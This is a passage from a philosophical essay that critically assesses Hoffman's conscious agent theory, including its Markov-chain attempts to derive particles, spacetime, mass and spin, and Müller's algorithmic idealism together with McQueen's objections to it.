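If x is the probability that green follows red and y is the probability that red follows green, every table of this kind has the rows (1 − x, x) and (y, 1 − y). In the example, x is 0.2 and y is 0.6.

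Suppose that in the long run the agent experiences red a fraction r of the time. Red can follow either red or green, so r must satisfy

r = (1 − x)r + y(1 − r)

which gives r = y/(x + y). For this agent, r is 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

The agent approaches this mixture wherever it starts. If it starts with red, the probability of red is 0.8 after one step, 0.76 after two and 0.752 after three. If it starts with green, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.72 and 0.744. The difference between the two cases is multiplied by 1 − x − y, here 0.2, at each step.

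If x + y = 1, this factor is zero, and the present experience has no effect on the next one. For example, with x = 0.25 and y = 0.75, both rows of the table are (0.75, 0.25). The matrix then has rank 1 instead of 2, which means that one row contains all its information.

### Combining and fusing

Hoffman and colleagues use these tables to describe how agents join together. They assume there are a great many agents with just one experience each, such as one that experiences only red and one that experiences only green. They treat these two as a single agent with two possible experiences. If x and y are both zero, red always follows red and green always follows green, so the two agents do not interact. They interact if x or y is greater than zero.

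This step has a gap. Hoffman and colleagues show that a pair of agents meets the definition of an agent by forming the product of their sets of experiences. But the product of a set containing only red and a set containing only green has one member, the pair red-and-green, and the table needs two. They also take it as an axiom that x and y can have any values from 0 to 1. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a suitable network can be constructed for every choice of values, which would make the axiom unnecessary.

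Their boldest claim is that on the line x + y = 1, where the two rows become the same, the two agents fuse into one agent with a single new experience. The new experience depends on the proportion of red in the mixture, so there is a continuous range of possible fusions. For three agents, the possible fusions would form a triangle, with one corner for each original experience.

The table for two steps in the example is Q multiplied by itself, and as the number of steps grows, the tables approach this line at x = 0.25 and y = 0.75. Over ten steps, the two rows differ by only about one ten-millionth, but the table for a single step never changes. If fusion depends on the rows being equal, whether this is one agent or two seems to depend on how long a period we consider.

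The mathematics also does not imply a new experience. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time and each toss is independent of the last, the table of probabilities for the next toss has identical rows for heads and tails, but heads and tails have not fused into a third result. A theorist may propose that experiences behave differently, but this is an additional assumption about consciousness, and it faces William James's objection that feelings packed together would remain separate.

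### What is assumed and what is derived

The theory therefore assumes more than the two starting points that Hoffman and colleagues name. Its assumptions about consciousness are:

- There are conscious experiences, and some follow others with certain probabilities.
- The world with which each agent interacts consists entirely of conscious agents.
- There are many agents with a single experience, and they can combine with any values of x and y.
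- When the rows of the table become equal, the agents become one agent with a new experience.

The mathematics gives the probability that one experience follows another, the long-run proportions of different experiences, and the speed at which an agent approaches those proportions. Hoffman and colleagues also say that networks of agents can compute anything a computer can, so they hope to build memory, intelligence and a self from such networks instead of assuming them.

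The mathematics does not make anything conscious. A thermostat also fits the six-part definition if X contains its two readings, "cold" and "warm", G contains "heat on" and "heat off", and W contains the temperatures of the room. Only the assumption that the members of X are experiences distinguishes a conscious agent from a thermostat. Percy similarly says that a mathematical model describes how something behaves but not what it is. Hoffman seems to agree, since he compares mathematics to the bones of an organism and consciousness to the living organism.

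Percy also thinks it is unsurprising that one can recover parts of physics from conscious agents. If networks of agents can carry out any computation, then with enough effort one could use them to model any calculation in physics. Deriving physics from agents would support the theory only if the physics followed naturally from simple assumptions about them.

The definition also leaves open how an agent's possible experiences become actual ones, which Hoffman and colleagues call an important limitation. Lloyd, also an idealist, asks in *Berkeley's archetypes v Hoffman's Conscious Agents* how agents communicate without a medium between them, and what keeps one agent from leaking into another. Every theory has to take something as basic, so this one may not need a medium. But it does need to explain what separates agents, because it begins without space and so cannot distinguish them by location.

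### Reducing an apple and reducing a pain

An idealist could treat an apple as Kim treated pain in his functional reduction:

| Step | Reducing a pain to a brain state | Reducing an apple to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Define it by its role | Pain is whatever tissue damage produces and whatever produces winces and groans | An apple is whatever falls when dropped, feeds us, and makes us seem to see and taste an apple |
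| Find what fills the role | The firing of certain nerve cells | Some network of conscious agents, which nobody has identified |
| Explain how it does so | Neuroscience explains how the firing leads to the winces | Someone would have to derive the apple's behavior from the agents' kernels |
| Keep or deny it | The pain exists and is the brain state | The apple exists and is the network |

The physicalist reduction of pain has trouble at the definition, which seems to omit how pain feels. Defining an apple is much less controversial, because being an apple is plausibly a matter of what a thing does and how it affects us. The idealist reduction has trouble at the next two steps, because nobody can say which agents make up an apple or why those agents would make anything fall.

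Hoffman suggests that matter does not look conscious because physicists describe only the long-run behavior of networks of agents. Similarly, from an airplane, you see the cars on a freeway as moving dots and cannot see the people inside. The two-experience agent illustrates how this could work. An agent with x = 0.1 and y = 0.3 has the same long-run mixture, 75% red, as the agent with x = 0.2 and y = 0.6, although their experiences follow one another in different patterns. A physical theory that described only the mixture would leave out this difference. This loss of detail would also make it hard to infer any particular network of agents from physics.

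Hoffman also rejects the last entry in the table. He and his colleagues say that we create each object with a glance and delete it when we look away. *Interfacing consciousness*, a later statement of the view, gives the probability that there really is an apple in front of me, however I observe it, as "almost certainly zero". They say that when a train is coming, there is a real danger whether we look or not, but the real thing is not a train.

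Even if reality is made of agents, it does not follow that trains stop existing when no one perceives them. We say that a gas is warm even though its moving molecules do not resemble the feeling of warmth. Similarly, if a network of agents does everything we expect of a train, we can say that the train is that network and that it keeps coming when we close our eyes. Hoffman rejects this because a train is supposed to be an object in space, and he thinks there is no space outside our perceptions. His argument works only if being in space is essential to being a train, and not merely part of how a train appears.

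The choice affects whether neurons can cause anything. Hoffman and colleagues say that neurons have no causal powers, just as a virtual racket has none. An idealist could instead follow Kim's solution for headaches and identify neurons with networks of agents. Neurons would then have the causal powers of those networks, and neuroscientists' explanations could remain true.

To identify objects with networks, the idealist has to specify which network each object is. Hoffman and colleagues have tried to do this for elementary particles by proposing a map from tables like Q to the mathematics of particle collisions.

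## Has any physics been derived from mental agents?

No one has yet derived physics from mental agents the way physicists derived the gas law from the motion of molecules. Hoffman and his collaborators tried to connect conscious agents with physics in 2014 and 2023, and have been trying again since 2024. Each time they found a resemblance between the mathematics of agents and that of some part of physics, but they have not derived any known law with its numerical values.

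All of these attempts start from the table that gives the probability of one experience following another. Mathematicians call a process governed by such a table a Markov chain.

### A wave that goes around a loop

In 2014, Hoffman and Prakash looked at what agents do in the long run. They describe two agents, each with two possible experiences and two possible actions, labeled 0 and 1. In their simplest case, each agent's experience determines its action, and its action determines the other agent's next experience. Four digits then describe the pair's state, and at each step every digit moves one place around a loop. For example, 1000 becomes 0100, then 0010, then 0001, then 1000 again.

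Any Markov chain with finitely many states eventually does something similar. It enters a set of states that it never leaves, and passes through some number d of groups of those states in a fixed order. (If d is 1, there is no cycle.) Let g be the number of the present group and n the number of steps so far. Hoffman and Prakash point out that certain functions from the theory of Markov chains have this form:

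exp[2πi(g/λ − n/λ)], where λ is d divided by a whole number

In quantum mechanics, a particle with a definite momentum and no forces acting on it has a wave function of this form:

exp[2πi(x/λ − t/T)]

Here x is the particle's position, t is time, λ is the wavelength and T is the period. The two expressions match if the group's number is the position, the number of steps is the time, and the wavelength equals the period. A particle's momentum is Planck's constant h divided by its wavelength, so a loop of four groups can have momentum h/4. Hoffman and Prakash concluded that particles are "vibrations not of strings but of interacting conscious agents".

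The match occurs because the functions depend only on the difference between g and n, which stays the same when each step adds 1 to both. When g returns to the start of the loop, the wave has completed a whole number of cycles, so its value doesn't change. Anything that goes around a loop at a steady rate, such as the hand of a clock, has functions like these.

In quantum mechanics, the wave function also gives the probability of finding the particle in each place, by a formula called the Born rule. In the chain, the table already gives the probabilities, and nobody has derived the Born rule from it.

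Mass is another difficulty. The wavelength and period in the chain are always equal, so every wave moves one group per step, much as light of every color moves through empty space at one speed. Hoffman and Prakash say their match is for nonrelativistic particles, but their energy formula, hc/λ, is the one for light. *Traces of Consciousness* (2024), a later paper on the same theory, adds the textbook formula for a slow particle of mass m, h²/(2mλ²). The two formulas agree only if m is h/(2λc), so a slow particle with any other mass doesn't fit the match.

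### Collisions and decorated permutations

A particle with no forces acting on it is the easiest case in quantum mechanics. The 2023 paper by Hoffman and colleagues addresses a harder one, collisions between particles, which physicists use to test their theories. The probability of each outcome comes from a number called a scattering amplitude. Physicists usually calculate it by adding up the ways the collision could unfold in space and time. For two gluons (the particles that hold quarks together) that collide and produce four, this takes hundreds of pages of algebra.

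In 1986, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a one-term formula for gluon collisions. Physicists later found more such shortcuts, and in 2013 they unified many of them in a geometric object called the amplituhedron, which does not describe a process in space and time. The diagrams behind this method correspond to decorated permutations, and Hoffman and colleagues proposed a rule for turning any finite Markov chain into a decorated permutation.

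An ordinary permutation rearranges a list. A decorated one can be pictured by placing the numbers from 1 to N around a circle and moving each clockwise, by at most one full lap, so that no two end up in the same place. A number that passes place N has N added to the place where it stops, so with nine numbers, 10 means place 1 on the second lap. A number that ends where it began has either stayed still or gone all the way around, and the decoration records which.

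The rule for a Markov chain has three parts:

- If the chain eventually leaves a state for good, that state stays still.
- Otherwise, find the state's class, meaning all the states that the chain can reach from it and return from. Move clockwise until you have met every other member of the class, and stop there.
- If the class has no other members, go a full lap.

Hoffman and colleagues give an example with nine states, in the classes {1, 5, 8}, {2}, {3, 4}, {6} and {7, 9}:

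| State | Where it goes | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | past 5 to 8 | 8 |
| 2 | a full lap | 11 |
| 3 | to 4 | 4 |
| 4 | past the end to 3 | 12 |
| 5 | past 8 and the end to 1 | 10 |
| 6 | a full lap | 15 |
| 7 | to 9 | 9 |
| 8 | past the end and 1 to 5 | 14 |
| 9 | past the end to 7 | 16 |

The decorated permutation is therefore [8, 11, 4, 12, 10, 15, 9, 14, 16]. If the chain eventually left state 2 for good, the second entry would be 2 instead of 11.

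With two states, only four results are possible. Take red as state 1 and green as state 2, with x again the probability of switching from red to green and y the probability of switching back:

| Probabilities | What happens | Permutation |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0, y = 0 | Each color lasts forever | [3, 4] |
| x > 0, y = 0 | Red gives way to green for good | [1, 4] |
| x = 0, y > 0 | Green gives way to red for good | [3, 2] |
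| x > 0, y > 0 | Each color keeps returning | [2, 3] |

Hoffman and colleagues list [3, 2] for y = 0 and [1, 4] for x = 0, which is the wrong way around by their own definition.

### What the permutation leaves out

The table of two-state results shows that the rule keeps only the information about which states can reach which. The permutation changes when y rises from zero to one in a billion, but not when y then rises to 1. The rule also gives [2, 3] both for two agents that have fused into one (x = 0.25, y = 0.75) and for two that have not (x = 0.2, y = 0.6). The theory uses fusion to explain new experiences, but fusion makes no difference to the physics that this rule produces.

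The rule also has trouble with three particles. Physicists can build all of their diagrams from two pieces, a white dot and a black dot, each with three lines. To read off the permutation, you follow each line inward and turn left at a white dot or right at a black one. With 1, 2 and 3 placed clockwise around it, a white dot gives [2, 3, 4] and a black dot gives [3, 4, 5]. Hoffman and colleagues say three-state chains are the smallest that can represent both.

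By their rule, however, no three-state chain gives [2, 3, 4]. State 1 would have to stop at 2, so 3 would not be in its class, and state 2 would have to stop at 3, so 3 would be in its class. But 1 and 2 would be in the same class, so this is impossible. Their list of the 27 three-state chains without randomness includes [3, 4, 5] twice and [2, 3, 4] not at all. They allow that larger chains may also represent three-particle collisions, but they don't say how.

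Even the right permutation would not be enough to calculate the amplitude of a collision, which also depends on how the particles are moving and, outside especially symmetrical theories, on their masses and spins. Hoffman and colleagues left these for later work, writing that it would be "intriguing to see" how they arise.

They do propose, in their agent–particle conjecture, that a particle is an aspect of how the dynamics of a class of agents projects onto a face of an amplituhedron. It is not obvious how to count particles on this proposal, because the diagram for the nine-state example has nine outer lines, each standing for a particle, but the chain has only five classes.

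### Watching a traffic light with one color hidden

Since 2024 the group has concentrated on what an observer sees of a larger process. Hoffman's example is a faulty traffic light whose colors follow one another with these probabilities:

| Color now | Next is red | Next is green | Next is yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Yellow | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

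Suppose you can't see green. You then see only reds and yellows, and they form a Markov chain of their own. To find its probabilities, first work out where a spell of green leads. Each time the light leaves green, it goes to red with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 and to yellow with probability 0.2. Then:

- Red to red is 0.2 directly, plus 0.3 × 0.8 by way of green, which makes 0.44.
- Red to yellow is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56.
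- Yellow to red is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54.
- Yellow to yellow is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.46.

The smaller table, with rows (0.44, 0.56) and (0.54, 0.46), is a trace of the larger one. *Traces of Consciousness* gives a general formula for the trace of any finite chain and proves that traces form a partial order, so a trace of a trace is also a trace of the original. On this theory, one agent observes another if the first agent's table is a trace of the second's, so an observer is always part of what it observes.

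Another theorem says that hiding some of a chain's states doesn't change the long-run proportions among the rest, provided that the chain can get from any state to any other. For example, the faulty light is red 30.7% of the time, green 37.5% and yellow 31.8%. Someone who can't see green sees red 49.1% of the time and yellow 50.9%. The ratio of red to yellow is 27 to 28 in both cases.

The group uses the partial order to define a "trace logic", in which a smaller table "entails" the larger one. The traces of any one table together obey the ordinary rules of "and", "or" and "not", but tables in general do not, because many pairs cannot be combined. For example, if two observers' tables disagree about the colors that both can see, no larger table has both as traces.

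These results are proven theorems about probability, and they would hold even if the states were positions in a board game. To get from them to physics, the group has to say which features of a chain correspond to which physical quantities, and those correspondences are conjectures.

### Clocks, rulers and the speed of light

*Consciousness And Its Spacetime Headset* is a 2025 prize essay by Hoffman from the Trace Institute, a research organization that develops the theory. Hoffman asks how many accounts of consciousness can derive Minkowski space, the spacetime of special relativity, and explain why the speed of light is the same for all observers in uniform motion. His answer is "Zero." He also says that physicalist theories explain zero particular experiences. He then sketches how trace logic might do better.

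According to special relativity, if two people are moving relative to each other, each finds that the other's clock runs slow. Hoffman gives each observer a counter that goes up by 1 whenever the observer sees a new state. Suppose a light cycles through red, green, blue and yellow, Fran can't see blue, and Sid can't see green. In each cycle Fran's counter advances by 3, but she can follow Sid's only through the two colors they both see, so his seems to her to advance by 2. In the same way, Fran's counter seems to Sid to advance by 2 while his own advances by 3.

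This has the symmetry of special relativity, but special relativity also gives the clock's rate, which falls by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the relative speed and c is the speed of light. If Fran's factor is 2/3, Sid is moving at about 75% of the speed of light. Hoffman proposes that clock time is the square root of counter time, which would make Sid's speed about 58% of the speed of light. The theory has no separate way to measure that speed, so neither figure can be checked. *Traces of Consciousness* similarly suggests getting the relative speed of two observers from the fraction of states that one of them misses. If speed is defined by how much a clock slows, Einstein's formula has not been derived.

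Hoffman measures the distance between two states as the square root of the average number of steps a chain takes to get from one to the other and back. Hiding some of the states in a regular cycle of N states shrinks this distance and slows the clock by the same factor, as special relativity requires. He proposes that such cycles are light, because no chain gets through its states faster, and that they approach flat spacetime as N grows.

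But in a regular cycle of N states, the round trip between any two of them takes exactly N steps, so all the states are the same distance apart. In three-dimensional space, at most four points can all be the same distance from one another. Someone would have to show how a cycle with a vast number of equally distant states turns into three-dimensional space.

### Mass and spin

*Traces of Consciousness* proposes that a particle's mass corresponds to the entropy rate of its chain, which measures how unpredictable the next state is on average. A regular cycle is perfectly predictable, so it has no mass, which fits light. The largest entropy rate for a chain with N states is log₂N, so to reach the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, about 1,836, a chain would need around 10⁵⁵² states, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. The proposal does not predict the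 ratio, because the chain's size is chosen to fit it and a chain that large could also have any smaller entropy rate.

The proposal matches spin to the determinant of the table, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much the table shrinks or flips a volume. A determinant of 0 gives spin 0, 1 or −1 gives spin 1, and anything in between gives spin ½. The determinant is 1 or −1 only if each state leads with certainty to one state and no two lead to the same one. The entropy rate is then zero, so every particle with spin 1 must be massless. This is true of photons, but the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak nuclear force, have spin 1 and are among the heaviest particles known.

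The group's newest documents are more cautious than Hoffman's essay, which concludes that the theory "explains what special relativity assumes". The Trace Institute's *Whitepaper*, a 2026 draft, presents the links to physics as eight conjectures. They cover special relativity, general relativity, the history of the universe, the failure of spacetime at very small scales, the wave function with the Born rule, the known elementary particles, scattering amplitudes, and quantum entanglement. It lists reconstructing physical laws quantitatively as future work. The Trace Institute's *A research program for the foundations of reality* likewise describes relativity and quantum theory as "conjectured" to follow from the long-run statistics of chains.

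### How the attempts do on the four tests

The first test for a reduction is whether one can describe the base without the target. The theory does well on this test, because one can write down the tables without mentioning space, mass or force. Hoffman and Prakash bring in h and c from physics only when they convert the length of a loop into momentum and energy.

The second test is whether the theory states how physical quantities correspond to properties of mental agents. Hoffman's group does better here than Leibniz did, because they say what position, time, mass and spin are supposed to be. This is an advance because it lets anyone check the proposals and find that the W boson does not fit them.

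The theory fails the third test because no one has yet derived a law of motion, a force or the outcome of a collision from it. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that explaining spacetime and objects is "a colossal project". Future work might produce a reduction, but so far they have only a hypothesis about what physics reduces to.

The fourth test is whether the base is simpler or has independent support. Hoffman and colleagues quote a challenge on this point from the philosopher Philip Goff. He says that finding the equations of physics was hard enough, that finding a deeper level of mathematics with precisely the same predictions would be harder still, and that he sees no motivation for trying. Hoffman and colleagues reply that physicists have already found structures beyond spacetime, such as the amplituhedron, and that their own aim is to show that these arise from agents, not to redescribe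 conventional physics.

Linking the agents to those structures would make the task smaller, because the theory would then inherit their predictions. But this reply gives no reason to include the agents, since a physicist could accept the amplituhedron without them. Hoffman includes them mainly because he thinks no physicalist theory can explain experience. That is a reason to want a theory that starts from experience, but it is not evidence that particles are made of experience.

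Percy points out that Hoffman and colleagues assume, without saying so, that if two mathematical structures match in the right way, the things one describes could produce the things the other describes. Percy considers this a plausible starting point but open to dispute. The rule for decorated permutations is also not specific to agents. Hoffman and colleagues note that it extends easily to any network of points and links, so it would assign a decorated permutation to a map of one-way streets.

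The same problem affects the definition of an agent, which has become simpler over time. In the *Whitepaper*, a conscious agent is a set of possible experiences, a rule giving the probabilities of moving between them, and a step counter. Things that are not conscious fit this definition too, just as a thermostat could meet the six-part version. Hoffman and Prakash answered an early version of this objection by pointing out that the same mathematics can have several uses. Physicists use the symmetry group SU(3) to describe both the colors and the flavors of quarks, and nobody objects that it therefore describes neither.

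They are right that a model of unconscious things can also be a model of conscious ones. But physicists have separate evidence for quark color and for quark flavor. If someone did derive special relativity from Markov chains, the derivation would work whether the states were experiences, voltages or anything else, so it could not show that the chains were conscious.

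## Can an external world be derived from first-person states alone?

Phenomenalists have no short law from which the order in our possible experiences would follow. Markus Müller, a physicist in Vienna, has proposed a law that might explain this order. His theory, algorithmic idealism, starts from a first person's momentary states and a rule for moving from one state to the next. Hoffman's conscious agents interact with one another, but Müller's theory assumes nothing around the first person. He has proved, for a simplified version of the theory, that everything can still appear to this person as if they lived in a world with laws.

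McQueen and Müller (2026) explain the theory and then debate it in *Realism about the external world*. Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher, thinks the physical world is fundamental. The two call their paper an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents write together to avoid misunderstanding each other.

### What will happen to me next?

We usually predict what we will experience next by working out where we are in the world and how the world will change. But suppose a machine will scan your brain tonight, and a computer will then run several slightly different copies of you. Physics describes one body now and several simulations later, but it gives no probability that you will wake up as a particular copy. Nobody else could test such a probability, because every copy would remember being you. A physicalist may conclude that there is nothing to be uncertain about. Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic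 idealism*, finds it absurd that someone could go through this and have no reason to expect one outcome over another.

He therefore treats the question as basic and answers it with two postulates:

1. There is an infinite set of "self states", and at each moment you are one of them. Everything there is to say about you at that moment, including your past and future, depends only on that state.
2. If you are in state x now, you will be in another state next, and which one it is will be random for you. The probability of each possible next state is the one that a universal method of induction would give it.

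Induction means predicting the future by extending past patterns. A universal method of induction would work in a very wide range of possible worlds, not just ours.

A self state includes your present experiences and your memories, conscious or not. It does not include the craters on the far side of the Moon, unless you have seen a photograph of them. Müller, like many philosophers, thinks of a mind as a pattern, but he drops their usual claim that the pattern exists in a particular brain at a particular place. On his view, "You are an unembedded pattern."

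Müller takes a rule for what a reasoner should believe and makes it a law about what happens, so the probabilities are chances of events, not anyone's opinions. An insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of falling, even if it expects nothing.

### States as strings of bits

The theorems concern a simplified version called the bit model, from *Law without law* (Müller 2017). A self state in this model is a finite string of 0s and 1s that grows by one bit at each step. You can think of the string as a code for all the relevant details of your brain. The choice of code does not matter, so turning every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0 would leave the predictions unchanged. Because the string only grows, nobody in the model forgets anything. Müller regards this as a defect and is working on a better version.

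The chance of the next bit comes from algorithmic probability. Take a universal computer, which can run any program, and choose its program by tossing a coin for each bit. The algorithmic probability of a string x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. A 20-bit program contributes 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, so strings that a short program can produce are the most likely. If your state is x, the chance that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), rescaled so that the chances of 0 and 1 add up to 1.

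Suppose your state so far is a string of n 1s. A short program can print 1s forever, and its length does not depend on n. To print exactly n 1s and then a 0, a program has to specify n, which takes about 10 extra bits if n is 1,000 and 20 if n is a million. Each extra bit halves the chance that coin tosses will produce the program. So the chance that the next bit is 0 is roughly 1 in 1,000 after a thousand 1s, and 1 in a million after a million. The chance is larger than roughly 1 in n when n has an unusually short description, as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ does.

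These figures are rough because there are infinitely many universal computers, and some need more bits than others to run the same program. For any two of them, the probabilities of a string differ by at most a constant factor, however long the string is. Müller counts something as a prediction only if it holds for every universal computer. The theory therefore gives no exact probability for your next state, since that probability could be almost anything depending on the computer chosen. But it implies that a regularity you have observed for long enough will probably continue.

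### How a world appears

Müller's main theorem concerns a brain in a possible world that a computer could simulate, including any randomness in its laws. Those laws give a probability for each change in the brain's state. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates these probabilities, then with probability at least 2^−K, the chances of your next states will converge to the ones the laws give the brain. If they do, you will in the long run have the experiences of someone living in that world.

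The proof has three steps:

1. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed algorithmic probability as a method of prediction. If a computable process is producing bits, predictions made in this way almost certainly approach the true probabilities, even if the predictor began with no idea what the process was.
2. Coin tosses have a chance of 2^−K of spelling out the world's shortest program. Every string is therefore at least 2^−K times as probable under algorithmic probability as it is in that world.
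3. In that world, the histories for which Solomonoff's method succeeds have a total probability of 1. By the second step, their total algorithmic probability is at least 2^−K.

Solomonoff's result is about what a scientist in a world should predict. Müller instead assumes that the predictions are the law and asks whether a world will appear.

For a world whose program is 100 bits long (K = 100), or about 12 characters of text, the theorem guarantees a probability of at least 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰. For K = 1,000, or about 125 characters, the guaranteed minimum is only about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Adding a line or two to a world's program therefore lowers the minimum by a factor of nearly 10²⁷¹. This is why Müller concludes that we should expect to find ourselves in a world with simple laws.

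The program must also specify your place in the world. Picking out one of the universe's roughly 10⁸⁰ particles can take 266 bits. So even a world with very short laws might have a K of several hundred bits for someone at a particular place in it.

The theorem does not show that a lawful world is likely to appear. The probabilities it guarantees are minimums, and the true ones may be much higher, but a minimum of 1 in 10³⁰ would still allow almost nobody to end up in such a world. Müller says he does not know whether the probabilities of settling into the various computable worlds add up to 1. He suggests that if people can forget, each major loss of memory gives them a fresh start, so a world would eventually appear, but he does not yet have the model with forgetting that this requires. McQueen and Müller nevertheless list the high probability of a simple, lawful world among the theory's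 predictions, and count its agreement with what we see as evidence for the theory.

If a world does appear, it will have a simple beginning, which Müller compares to the Big Bang. A computation with a short program begins in a simple state and becomes more complicated as it runs, so someone who used the world's laws to work backward would arrive at that simple state. The world is not fundamental on his view, but there is still reason to avoid being hit by a brick, because the world's laws reliably predict the pain.

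### Will your friend see what you see her see?

So far, the theory concerns one person. Suppose you now live as if in a certain world, and your friend's brain in that world also encodes a self state. The laws of your world give the chance that you will see her watch the sun rise tomorrow. The second postulate gives the chance that she will see it, which depends only on her state. These would be the same event in an ordinary physical world, but they are separate events in Müller's theory, so he needs a theorem to show that their chances agree.

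The proof applies Solomonoff's result to your friend. Her state contains a great deal of information about your world, so a perfect inductive reasoner who knew her state would discover the world's laws and use them to predict her future. As her state grows, her own chances therefore approach the chances she has under your world's laws. The theorem assumes that she keeps acquiring information forever and never loses any.

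The two sets of chances can come apart in several situations:

- Her state contains too little information. If it takes 1,000 bits to specify your world's laws and her place in it, and her whole state has a 100-bit description, nothing in it points to your world. Müller argues that the people we meet have more than enough.
- Somebody interferes with a simulation. Imagine a computer that simulates a simple world with an inhabitant called Charlie. You place a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside her house, and the Charlie on your screen is astonished. But you have not changed the state she was in, and induction from that state predicts another ordinary day. So Charlie herself will probably go on living in a world without the rabbit.
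- Somebody dies. Alice may have a 99% chance of seeing a meteorite kill Bob. But every state has a successor, so Bob must go on to something else. In the bit model he would survive with all his memories, which Müller thinks is probably a result of leaving out forgetting.

Müller first called figures like the astonished Charlie on the screen "probabilistic zombies", and now calls them "probabilistic changelings". They are very unlikely continuations of the person you knew, but they may be as conscious as anyone else, so they are not zombies in Chalmers's sense.

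Müller infers that switching off a simulation does not kill its inhabitants, because the same states would follow one another whether or not anyone ran it. For the same reason, Müller infers that simulating someone's suffering does no harm if nothing from outside enters the simulation. In *Algorithmic Idealism I*, Sienicki (2024) objects that a law about which states follow which cannot settle moral questions without further premises about welfare and identity.

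Müller also uses the agreement theorem to answer the charge of solipsism. He adds that every possible self state exists in the way that numbers do, so the theory includes many other minds. But the theorem compares probabilities and does not show that your friend's states are conscious.

### Brains that form by chance

Müller's main argument for the theory is that it solves some puzzles about observers. The best known concerns "Boltzmann brains". In a universe that lasts long enough, particles moving at random will occasionally form an exact copy of your brain, with false memories of a life on Earth. In some cosmological models, these copies vastly outnumber brains that evolved. If you are equally likely to be any of the brains that match yours, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain and are about to see chaos. But then your memories of learning cosmology are also false, so the reasoning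 undermines itself. Some cosmologists therefore want to reject any model that predicts too many Boltzmann brains.

According to Müller, you are the state that all the brains share, not one particular brain among them. McQueen and Müller compare the mistake to thinking that the number five is the number of fingers on one hand and not the other. You can still ask whether your next experiences will be ordinary or chaotic. With 10⁹⁰ Boltzmann brains and one ordinary brain, counting gives odds of 10⁹⁰ to 1 in favor of chaos. Algorithmic probability favors an ordinary day, because no short program makes both your present state and a chaotic future likely. A program that picks out random fluctuations is short, but it has almost no chance of producing your state. A program that searches for a fluctuation with exactly your state has to contain a full description of that state, which makes the program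 extremely long. A program that simulates a world with simple laws and a planet contributes much more to your state's algorithmic probability, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

If this is right, cosmologists cannot use Boltzmann brains to rule out their models. But only someone who already accepts the second postulate has a reason to believe it. Sienicki therefore calls it a prediction of the theory, not a solution cosmologists can adopt.

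### What are the chances chances of?

McQueen's first objection is that the second postulate is not well defined. The postulate gives the chance that "you" will be in a certain state next, and he asks what "you" refers to. He offers Müller two options from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

One option is that selves exist in addition to the states and jump from one to another, like souls. There would then be a definite number of selves, but Müller's treatment of Boltzmann brains depends on there being no such number. It would also be unclear where the self goes when surgeons divide a brain and each half lives on in a new body. The self would have about a 50% chance of jumping into either half, and the other half would have no one in it.

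The other option is that a self is just a series of suitably connected states. For Parfit, continuity in space and time helps to connect them, but Müller's states are not in space or time. The contents of the states cannot connect them either. Your present state could be followed by one of reading the next sentence, rereading the first, or throwing the page away, and all of these successors exist and have some probability. If a self by definition follows the most probable path, nothing improbable can happen to anyone.

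Müller replies that the theory contains only states and doesn't need selves. Physicists still disagree about what quantum probabilities mean but use them successfully. In Müller's example, somebody duplicates Alice, then duplicates every copy in each later round. After ten rounds, 1,024 people remember being Alice. All of them are equally conscious, and no record shows which one she "really" became. Before the first round, Alice still has a definite private chance of ending up as each of them. Some of the 1,024 will have histories so unlikely that they reject the theory, but Müller says you are very unlikely to end up as one of them.

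This last step assumes an answer to McQueen's question. All 1,024 people exist, and apart from the numbers the theory assigns them, nothing in it makes one of them Alice's future more than another. The comparison with quantum theory also fails in an important respect. Physicists can repeat an experiment thousands of times and compare the results with the probabilities, and everyone can inspect the records. McQueen and Müller agree that this is not possible in general for Müller's chances.

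### Does a random brain's state reveal its surroundings?

McQueen's second objection concerns Boltzmann brains. A self state contains more than what you are conscious of. In Müller's own example, an insect's nervous system may register the table's edge without the insect being aware of it. The outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might likewise register the chaos around it. Induction from the brain's full state would then predict that it will fall apart, and the claim that chaos is unlikely would fail. McQueen adds that defining self states to exclude this information would be ad hoc, and that, for all you know, you are in such a state.

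Müller accepts that chaos would be likely for a state that contained information about a Boltzmann brain's surroundings, but he argues that almost no Boltzmann brain has such a state. When particles come together at random, the state of one region is almost independent of the state of the next, so the brain carries practically no information about its surroundings, even unconsciously. An evolved brain does carry such information, because its surroundings helped to shape it.

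This is a good answer about typical Boltzmann brains, but whether it tells you which state you are in is less clear, since you know only the conscious part of your state and many complete states share that part. Müller appeals to what is true of "the vast majority" of Boltzmann brains, but his theory was supposed to make their numbers irrelevant. He needs a rule for assigning probabilities to the part of your state that you cannot observe.

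### What each side conceded

McQueen and Müller agreed in advance that success would mean either McQueen conceding that new arguments could answer an objection to the theory, or Müller conceding that the theory needed revision or new ideas. In their closing evaluation, they call two objections valid. One is that the meaning of the probabilities needs more work, and Müller explicitly agrees. The other is that previous publications do not sufficiently explain how people should form expectations when they know only part of their own state.

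McQueen concedes less. He had argued that the trouble with the probabilities might be a fundamental problem with the framework, but the joint evaluation describes both objections as calls for clarification rather than changes to the postulates. He does not say that Müller's replies convinced him, and the two leave readers to decide whether the theory has met the challenge.

They also correct critics who claimed that life should be boring if induction determines the future. Simple rules can produce very surprising results, and ordinary physics has simple laws without making life dull.

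### Is this idealism?

McQueen and Müller describe self states as abstract objects, like numbers, that are "neither material nor mental". A person under anesthesia is in a self state, and the theory even applies to a hard disk that stores video of Times Square. They call the view a form of idealism because it treats first-person states as fundamental and not dependent on a physical world.

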